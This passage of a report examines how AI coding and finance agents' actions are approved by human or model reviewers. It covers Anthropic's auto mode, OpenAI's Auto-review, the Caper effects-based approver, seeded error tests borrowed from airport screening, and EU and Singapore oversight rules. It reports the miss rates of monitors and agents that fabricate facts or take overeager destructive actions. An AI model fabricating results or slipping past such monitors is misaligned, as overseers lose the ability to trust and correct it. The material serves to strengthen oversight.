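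These percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often (6.3 divided by 2.4), the two modes would have caused serious harm in the same share of all sessions. That is possible, because auto mode sessions tend to run longer, and a blocked attempt might be enough to raise a flag. But longer sessions also include more actions, so equal harm per session would mean less harm per action.

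Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or compare the model's grades with a person's. The "manual" sessions may also include harmful actions that nobody saw before they ran, because many users let some commands run without a prompt. The comparison makes it unlikely that auto mode is much worse than the way users ordinarily approve actions, but it provides little evidence about how auto mode compares with careful review.

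### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox where, by default, it can edit project files and run local commands without asking but can't use the network. When an action needs to go outside the sandbox, Codex requests approval. If Auto-review is on, a separate Codex agent decides whether to grant it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox, and for the other 720 the agent asks to leave it. Auto-review approves 713 of these requests and denies seven. After four of the denials the agent finds a safer way, and after the other three it stops and asks the user, who therefore answers three requests instead of 720.

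Auto-review blocked about 0.9% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Some of those blocks may have been correct, since users approve nearly everything. It missed 9.7% of invented overeager actions. That looks better than auto mode, which missed 17%, but Anthropic tested auto mode on real cases, which may be harder.

The two companies disagree about what the approver should read. OpenAI's approver, as described in the manual *Auto-review*, sees the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, but rarely does. It could therefore check where a job number came from, which Anthropic's approver can't do, but it also sees the agent's account of events, which could mislead it. The published error rates can't show which choice is better, because they were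 measured on different cases.

Auto-review stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. Auto-review then checks the action again and can still deny it, despite the user's approval, if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Auto-review doesn't check what the agent does inside the sandbox, where OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that harm is still possible. The default settings also let commands read most files on the computer, which can include stored keys, but commands can't upload them without a network connection. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review isn't meant to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Both companies test their approvers against deliberate attacks, but neither presents its approver as a guarantee.

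### Judging effects instead of commands

A command's text may not reveal what the command does. For example, "make clean" runs whatever steps a project's build file lists under "clean". These could delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. An approver that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built an approver called Caper that runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, which has no network connection, then runs the command in that environment and holds back its output. It records which files changed and how, which connections the command attempted, and whether it read stored passwords or keys. A separate model reads a short report of these effects alongside the user's task. The changes stay if the model approves, but if it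 refuses, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

The team used two sets of tasks. SABER contains 682 ordinary development requests that cause harm if the agent carries them out naively. YoloFS-Ext, which the team built, has 102 tasks in which a tool does the requested job but also deletes or overwrites a file that nobody mentioned. Each of these tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request, files and command but a harmless tool, so an approver that blocks the twin is wrong.

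| Approver | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

In this test, auto mode used an OpenAI model as the approver and a Chinese open-weight model as the agent, so its figures don't describe the product Anthropic ships. But Caper inside Claude Code used the same two models, so the gap between those rows comes from the difference in design.

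When the team removed the effects report, the same approving model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because it couldn't tell them from the dangerous tasks. When a model predicted the effects from the code instead of observing them, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Only observing the effects reduced both kinds of error. With a weaker approving model, observed effects cut needless blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, so good evidence may not be enough for a weak approver.

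Another comparison tested whether the agent could judge the effects itself. After each command, the researchers showed it a summary of its file changes and let it undo the changes. It undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. The harm remained in 33 of the other 36.

Caper took about three seconds per decision and raised the cost of a SABER task from 0.6 to 1.9 cents. It blocked nearly a quarter of all commands on SABER, and the agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks, down from 57.4% with no approver. Caper's 1% false-positive rate on the twins may therefore not hold for more varied work. The team corrected SABER's scoring, but Caper also had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring, at 9.0%.

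Caper covers only shell commands, and it can undo only what happens inside the saved environment. It could test a script on a copy of the ledger, but it couldn't undo a bank transfer.

### Predicting what the user would say

An approver could also learn from a person's past answers and answer as that person would. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this on decisions about sharing personal data. They asked 205 people to train an imagined assistant for tasks such as booking travel and managing money. For each piece of data, participants could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share".

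A language model then predicted each person's answers from their earlier answers, age, education and attitudes to privacy, and from the choices of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. Always predicting "share" would have been right about 69% of the time. With no past answers from the person, the model was right only 66.9% of the time. With one to four past answers, that rose to 77.7%.

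The model was less accurate where errors matter more. It was right every time about fitness goals and hobbies, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details, mostly because it withheld details that people would have shared. It also wrongly shared 15.2% of what people wanted to keep private. When it answered only if it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered only about a quarter of the requests, and the person would have to answer the rest.

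The researchers tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers. On average, participants gave one of those answers in about 45% of cases and wanted the assistant to ask again in the rest. The 85.1% figure therefore applies only to decisions that people were willing to hand over.

A model that perfectly predicts a person's decisions would also repeat that person's mistakes. Nine in ten participants shared data that a task didn't need in at least 15% of requests. When they wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it more than three-quarters of the time. An approver trained on their answers would learn to do the same. Predicting a person's answer suits questions of taste, such as whether an assistant may see someone's music history, but it is a poor way to decide whether a payment is correct, because the manager's habits don't affect what the company owes Northfield.

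### The case for and against

Unlike a person, a model doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's catch rate stayed level through long sessions, while the testers' much lower rate fell. A model also answers within seconds, so it can check every command. A company can test it on hundreds of known cases in an afternoon, which would be impractical with a manager. Trębacz and colleagues add that the working agent is under pressure to treat an approval request as an obstacle, while a separate approver has no task to finish.

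The first worry is that the approver will share the agent's mistakes. OpenAI's reviewer "is itself a Codex agent", and in March 2026 Anthropic's approver ran on one of its own Claude models. Claude Code's approver also reads the same project instruction file as the agent, so an out-of-date line in it can mislead both. Suppose the approver shares a fraction *s* of the agent's errors and always misses those, and misses a fraction *m* of the rest. Its overall miss rate is

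*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*.

If *m* is 17% and the approver shares a fifth of the agent's errors, the miss rate doubles to about 34%. Anthropic's 17% already includes this overlap because it was measured on an agent's real errors, but a rate measured on invented errors may not. Companies should therefore test an approver on their own agent's real mistakes. An approver from another developer might share fewer of the agent's errors, but none of these studies measures how much that helps.

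The approving model also has only the information that somebody has written down. The finance manager may know that the owner promised Northfield early payment, or that the company is disputing another supplier's bill. If a developer tells Claude Code "don't push until I review", the approver enforces it, but even that written instruction can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic's manual recommends a permission rule for anything that has to last.

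It is also unclear who answers for the decision. If a colleague approves a wrong payment, the manager can ask why, and can retrain or replace them. An automated approver can give a reason too, but nobody can hold it responsible. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. People already answer for automatic systems they set up, such as a standing order at the bank, but a standing order does the same thing every month, while nobody can foresee how a model will judge a new case. Whoever turns on an automated approver is therefore accepting an error rate, and should know what it is.

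The approver can also change, as a human approver can. Before version 2.1.211 of Claude Code, auto mode allowed the agent to upload code only to certain branches of a project. Since then it has allowed uploads to any branch except those whose names mark them as release targets. Anthropic's manual documents the change, but a developer who relied on the old limit could easily have missed it. A company can replace the default rules with its own fixed list, but it then loses any protections that Anthropic adds later. The fingerprint of the configuration should therefore include the approver's model and rules, and a change to either is a reason to rerun the tests.

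### What remains for the person

People still have to write the rules, and this now matters more than answering prompts because one bad exception can let through every action it covers. They can also keep certain decisions for themselves. In Claude Code, a rule can force a prompt that only a person can answer before every upload of code. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who uses auto mode for all his coding. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he turns auto mode off and checks each review before it goes out.

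Anthropic's Claude Code team bases the number of human approvals a code change needs on its risk, according to @IT's *まだPRで疲弊してるの？*, a Japanese trade press report. Automated reviewers check every change, and a model then rates its risk. Low-risk changes, such as documentation, need no human approval if they pass the automated checks. Ordinary product changes need one person's approval, and the riskiest need two. A second model can flag a change for human approval even when the risk rating doesn't require it.

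Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to reverse fell by over 40%. The team tracks how many human approvals each change needs, and treats a rise in reversals or incidents as a sign that it has only moved the work elsewhere. These are Anthropic's own figures, and reversals count only the faults that somebody noticed. Mistakes in software are also unusually easy to undo, because the team can switch off a faulty feature within minutes.

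As in the earlier break-even calculation, suppose that 2% of payments are wrong and that asking the manager costs €20. Suppose also that a second model catches 83% of the wrong payments at almost no cost, a rate that comes from coding and is probably too high for invoices. A manager who catches 60% does worse than the model at any amount. If the manager catches 95%, the extra 12 percentage points are worth €20 only when the possible loss exceeds about €8,300.

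If the manager checks only payments that the model has already approved, the check helps only when it catches a bad payment the model missed. If the manager catches 60% of those, the check pays for itself once the possible loss exceeds about €9,800. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, and at that rate the possible loss would have to exceed about €118,000.

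The manager therefore adds most by checking information the model can't see. At the furniture company, a second model could approve searches, email drafts and routine ledger entries, and hold any payment that doesn't match the supplier's statement. The manager would decide on held payments and payments to new or changed accounts after the bookkeeper has phoned the supplier.

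## How can an organisation tell whether its checkpoint works?

Testing a person takes more preparation than testing an automated approver. The organisation has to mix requests it knows are wrong with real ones and count how many of the wrong ones the person stops. Airports have long done this with baggage screeners. Their experience suggests that the method works but needs more tests than a small office could supply.

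### What the usual records leave out

A checkpoint's log normally records the number of requests, the share approved and the time each decision took. When dangerous requests are rare, the approval rate is almost the same whether approvers catch most of them or only a few. The number of approvals measures only how much work went through the checkpoint. Approvers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether the checkpoint works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, most of the programmers who missed a silent defect had rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

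IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, recommends tracking how often approvers reject or change the agent's actions, how long they take, and whose decisions differ most from their colleagues'. These figures are useful warnings, but a fall in rejections from 3% to 1% could mean either that the agent has improved or that the approver has stopped reading. Response times are a little more informative, because an approver who responds in four seconds cannot have opened both an invoice and a supplier's statement. A two-minute response proves less, since the approver may have been on the phone.

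The company could also have an auditor recheck a random sample of approved payments. Suppose 2% of requests are wrong and the approver catches 60% of them. About 0.8% of the approved payments are then wrong, so the auditor would recheck a thousand payments to find about eight errors, which is much more work than planting errors.

### What airports learned from planted threats

Real bombs are so rare at airports that nobody can judge screeners by how many they find. In 2006, undercover agents tried to carry fake bombs or bomb parts through security. Police Magazine (2007) reported that screeners missed them in 75% of 70 tests at Los Angeles and 60% of 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare.

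Because each such covert test needs a person with a bag, many airports also use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote a 1964 remark that people had often suggested it for radar monitors and factory inspection.

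Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags carried one. They first asked how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. To raise reliability from *r*₁ to *r*₂, an airport has to multiply the number of projections by

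*k* = *r*₂(1 − *r*₁) ÷ (*r*₁(1 − *r*₂)).

In the first half-year, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Textbooks prefer 0.9 when a score has consequences for the person, and reaching it takes about 3.9 times as many projections, or roughly 360 per screener. Averaged over the four years, it took 125 projections per screener to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9.

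The team compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which screeners found 79% of the real prohibited items. Screeners with better projection scores also did better in the covert tests. This is good evidence that scores on planted errors reflect the ability to detect real ones, although an earlier study found the link in one data set but not in another. Screeners also caught a larger share of the projections than of the real items, so a seeded score is better treated as an upper estimate of real detection.

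The measure became less reliable over time. As the average score rose towards 90% and above, it became harder to distinguish between screeners, and the number of projections needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled to 189. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images as scores approach 90%.

### Planting wrong requests among real ones

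A seeded test for an AI agent works the same way. The company builds a request that it knows to be wrong, puts it in the approver's queue and records the answer. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, an early study of the airport data, recommends a large library of threats that represent what screeners have to detect. For an agent, the library should therefore copy the errors that agents make. Wang and colleagues, who traced the origin of faults in 95 failed runs, found mostly wrong decisions and fabrications, meaning facts or results that the agent asserted without having observed them. For payments, the library might include these:

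| Seeded request | What a careful approver could notice |
|---|---|
| A second payment of an invoice | The company paid it last week from another account |
| A payment that ignores a credit note | The supplier's statement shows a smaller debt |
| A payment to a fraudster's account | The account number changed three days ago, after an email |
| A payment for goods that never came | The agent cites a delivery note that doesn't exist |
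| A correct payment that looks odd | The account is new, but the bookkeeper confirmed it by phone |

The last row measures needless refusals. If the test included no requests that should be approved, an approver could score 100% by refusing everything. The airport study couldn't measure false alarms because its system logged only total rejections, and many rejected bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

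The approver must not be able to recognise a test. Airports can test baggage screeners by projecting fake threats into X-ray images, but Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images may undermine this method. In an earlier study, screeners judged about a third of one airport's projected images unrealistic. Test payments should therefore use real suppliers and ordinary amounts, arrive at ordinary times, and be built by the same software as every other request.

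The tests must also be harmless. Anthropic changed only the text on its testers' screens, and a company can do much the same with payments. The screen shows a test proposal that the payment process has no record of, so approving it pays nobody. Neither the agent nor the approver should be able to read the list of tests. Once the approver has decided, the software should reveal the test, before anybody phones the supplier or enters a payment in the ledger. At airports, screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projected image, which is one reason why Buser and colleagues want covert tests to continue as well.

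Airports typically project threats onto 1% to 4% of bags. At a similar rate of 2%, the developer who answers 2,000 prompts a month, four of them dangerous, would see 40 more bad requests, raising their share from 0.2% to about 2%. People catch a larger share of targets when targets are less rare, so the tests would probably raise the catch rate as well as measure it. The measured rate would then hold only while the tests continue. The tests should come at irregular intervals, because the alertness that follows a visible failure may fade after one good request.

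Training results may not show how well people review in ordinary work. The training program X-Ray Tutor adjusts its difficulty as the learner improves, so a learner's score doesn't show how many real threats they would catch. People in training also know to look for something, as the players of the scalex.dev game did, so they probably catch more than they would on the job.

### What 40 out of 50 proves

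Suppose an approver catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, or 80%. A different 50 would have given a somewhat different result. The Wilson formula gives a range for the true catch rate, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of tests, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

If an approver catches 40 of 50 errors (*p* = 0.8, *n* = 50), the range for their true catch rate is 67% to 89%. They could plausibly be missing as many as one error in three or as few as one in nine.

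Comparing two approvers, or two designs of the same screen, takes more tests. If one really catches 80% and the other 60%, the company needs about 82 tests of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 of each, it would miss the difference about four times in ten. It needs nearly 300 of each to tell 80% from 70%. Checking a single approver against a fixed standard takes fewer tests, and about 43 are enough to show that somebody who catches 80% is better than a 60% standard.

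The overall catch rate can also hide which errors the approver misses. An approver who catches 40 of 50 planted errors might have caught all 40 wrong amounts and missed all ten changed bank accounts, the kind of error that loses money permanently. Missing all ten makes a true catch rate above about 26% unlikely for that kind of error. Catch rates also differed widely between the defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, so companies should report each kind separately and plant more of the costly ones.

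At one seeded payment a month, the furniture company would need more than four years to accumulate 50, so it can't measure its finance manager this way. The vendor of its invoice agent could plant the same errors at all of the vendor's customers, with their consent, and publish how often approvers using the standard screen catch each kind. That would measure the screen more than any particular manager, but it would show whether the design gives approvers a chance to catch the errors.

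### Is there time for a real review?

A checkpoint can fail because approvers have too little time. If a proper review takes *m* minutes and an approver spends a share *u* of each hour reviewing, they can properly review 60*u*/*m* requests an hour.

If a wholesaler's agent sends fifteen payment requests an hour and a proper review takes four minutes, one approver would have to review without a pause for the whole eight-hour day. Four minutes is about how long participants in Microsoft's test of a better review screen took to catch a wrong answer. European rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes off. On that schedule, an approver could review for 40 minutes an hour, enough for ten requests, so the wholesaler would need two approvers or a third fewer requests. If one approver took those breaks and still cleared the queue,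 each request would get at most two minutes and forty seconds.

The right length of a shift is uncertain even at airports. *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre CASRA, cites a study in which screeners under high workload began to miss more after ten minutes, by 2% at first and then at an increasing rate. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that, despite the 20-minute limit, researchers know little about how performance changes over time. Reading invoices is slower and more varied than screening bags, so the limit may not apply. The wholesaler can find its own limit by comparing the share of seeded requests that reviewers catch early and late in a session.

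### How much review does an agent need?

The number of reviewers needed also depends on the agent, and on more than its accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In one type of case, the agent searches an intensive-care patient's record to decide whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and states its confidence as a percentage. The clinic would accept verdicts above some level of confidence and send the rest to a person.

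If the agent decides a share *c* of the cases alone and gets a share *a* of those right, and the reviewers reach the right verdict in a share *h* of the rest, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the cases right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To meet the same reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so the clinic could leave more cases to it.

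The team used half of the cases to choose each system's confidence threshold, aiming five points above the target, then applied that threshold unchanged to the other half. A system passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval, not just its average, was above 76%. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% with very little review, but it failed because its lower limit was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no usable threshold met the target short of sending every case to a person.

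Comparing models at a single target can exaggerate differences in how much review they need. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and gave better confidence signals, but it needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable level went well past the target.

The larger weakness is that Chatrath and colleagues didn't have anyone review cases and instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. They did calculate how accurate reviewers would have to be for each system to pass, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A clinic whose reviewers got 40 of 50 test cases right couldn't tell whether GPT-5.4 qualifies, because the reviewers' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The clinic's tests would have to include correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, since reviewers can also change a right answer to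 a wrong one.

### Loosening and tightening

With these measurements, a company can decide which checkpoints to remove. The wholesaler could proceed like this:

1. *Define a narrow class of action.* IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, scored each type of IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles password resets and similar requests alone (60% of the total), needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and may not touch security changes or releases to live systems. The wholesaler's class might be payments under €2,000 to suppliers whose account hasn't changed for a year and whose statement matches.
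2. *Set the standard before collecting the evidence.* Otherwise it is tempting to accept whatever the agent achieves.
3. *Keep the checkpoint while somebody else audits the agent's requests.* All the requests should come from one configuration. The auditor has to judge the agent's requests as submitted, before the approver's corrections. If 300 in a row are right, the error rate is probably below 1%.
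4. *Compare the checkpoint's benefit with its cost.* By the earlier break-even rule, the error rate times the catch rate times the unrecoverable loss has to exceed the cost of asking. The cautious choice is the highest plausible value of both rates, here 1% and 89%. If asking costs €20, the company can drop the prompt where the possible loss is below about €2,250.
5. *Replace the prompt with an audit after the fact.* Dayos has a reviewer check a selection of its agent's automatic decisions every two weeks.

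The fourth step can mislead when the catch rate is low. At 13.6%, the same calculation would justify dropping the prompt for losses up to about €14,700, but only because the approver rarely stops anything. That is no reason to trust the agent. Before dropping the prompt, the company should ask whether it could bear the losses with no checkpoint. If it couldn't, it has to repair the checkpoint or stop the agent from taking that action.

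The conditions for suspending the permission should be written down from the start. Suppose the wholesaler audits 100 automatic payments a month and suspends the permission if it finds four or more errors. An agent with a 1% error rate would lose the permission by chance in about 2% of months, while an agent whose rate had risen to 5% would lose it in 74% of them. One payment to a fraudster should suspend it immediately.

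Changes to the agent should cancel its permission until it has passed its regression set. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three cases. If only the target, the review cost or the assumed skill of reviewers changes, the company can recalculate from its existing records. If the definition of a correct result changes, it can score the saved runs again, provided they contain everything the new definition needs. If the model, harness, tools or type of work changes materially, it has to run the agent again. IMDA adds changes in the business and in the law as reasons for a review. The permission should also lapse if nobody does the audit.

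An organisation can loosen its controls in stages. According to IMDA, GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, on low-risk systems and without outside tool servers. During that stage it built central logging and a way to connect to approved tool servers. It then widened access to other agencies and later to contractors.

### Who answers for a bad approval?

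IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It suggests dividing the responsibility, with leaders setting the permitted uses, product teams building and testing the agent, and users following the rules and reporting faults. Responsibility is still hard to assign when an approver said yes to something that almost anyone would have approved.

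An approver's responsibility for a mistake depends on whether they had a real chance to catch it. They needed evidence that would have looked different if the request had been right, enough time to read it, the knowledge to understand it, and the freedom to refuse without getting into trouble. The company can keep records of all of these. The finance manager approved €18,400 from a prompt that showed only a name, a sum and four digits, so nothing on the screen could have revealed the credit note. Whoever designed and accepted that prompt is responsible for the mistake. If the screen had shown an unexplained difference of €2,300 and the manager had clicked yes within three seconds, much of the responsibility would be the manager's.

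Seeded tests, which plant known errors among the requests, help to settle cases where it is unclear whether the approver or the company is at fault. If most trained approvers miss a planted error, it is unfair to blame the one who misses a real error of the same kind, and the company has known about the weakness since the tests. Approvers who can blame the screen may stop trying, but the same records would also show whether colleagues with the same screen and workload usually caught the error.

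Seeded scores are a weaker basis for judging individuals. Textbooks recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, and a screener at the airport had to see 214 projections in six months to reach that level. At a seeding rate of 3%, each of the wholesaler's two approvers would see about 230 seeded cases in the same period, which is enough only if approvers differ from one another as much as screeners do. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, which seems a sensible first response for approvers too. Some airports go further and reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

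### What the law and official guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate, made while the Commission was preparing the law, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements at all. The high-risk rules probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that pays a furniture maker's suppliers.

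The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely from their bodies or faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

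The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original date was 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

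Singapore's framework is guidance, and it is more specific about agents. IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually. It also recommends short requests that make the risk clear, approvers who know the subject, and regular audits of whether their oversight still works. If no approver is reachable, the system should refuse the action.

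| Requirement | Source | What a company can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Effective oversight | Article 14 | The catch rate on seeded requests, for each kind of error |
| Awareness of automation bias | Article 14 | Attendance at training, and the catch rate when the agent's wrong answer looks convincing |
| Power to override and stop | Article 14 | Whether a drill stops the agent, and how quickly |
| Separate confirmation by two people | Article 14, for remote identification | The catch rate of the pair, and whether the second person decided without seeing the first answer |
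| Approval before irreversible actions | IMDA | The share of such actions in the log with a matching approval |
| Audits of human oversight | IMDA | Rejection rates and response times, which don't give the catch rate |

Awareness of automation bias is the hardest requirement to measure. Approvers can pass a course on it and still approve a wrong payment that looks plausible. Two approvers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, but an error that looks right is likely to fool both.

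Neither text sets a minimum catch rate or mentions tests with planted errors as a way to check on overseers. But Article 14 uses the word "effectively", and a provider that has to show its oversight is effective could cite its results from such tests, including the number and kinds of errors planted. Those results would also need updating, since the Commission notes that a substantial modification of a high-risk system may require a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements.
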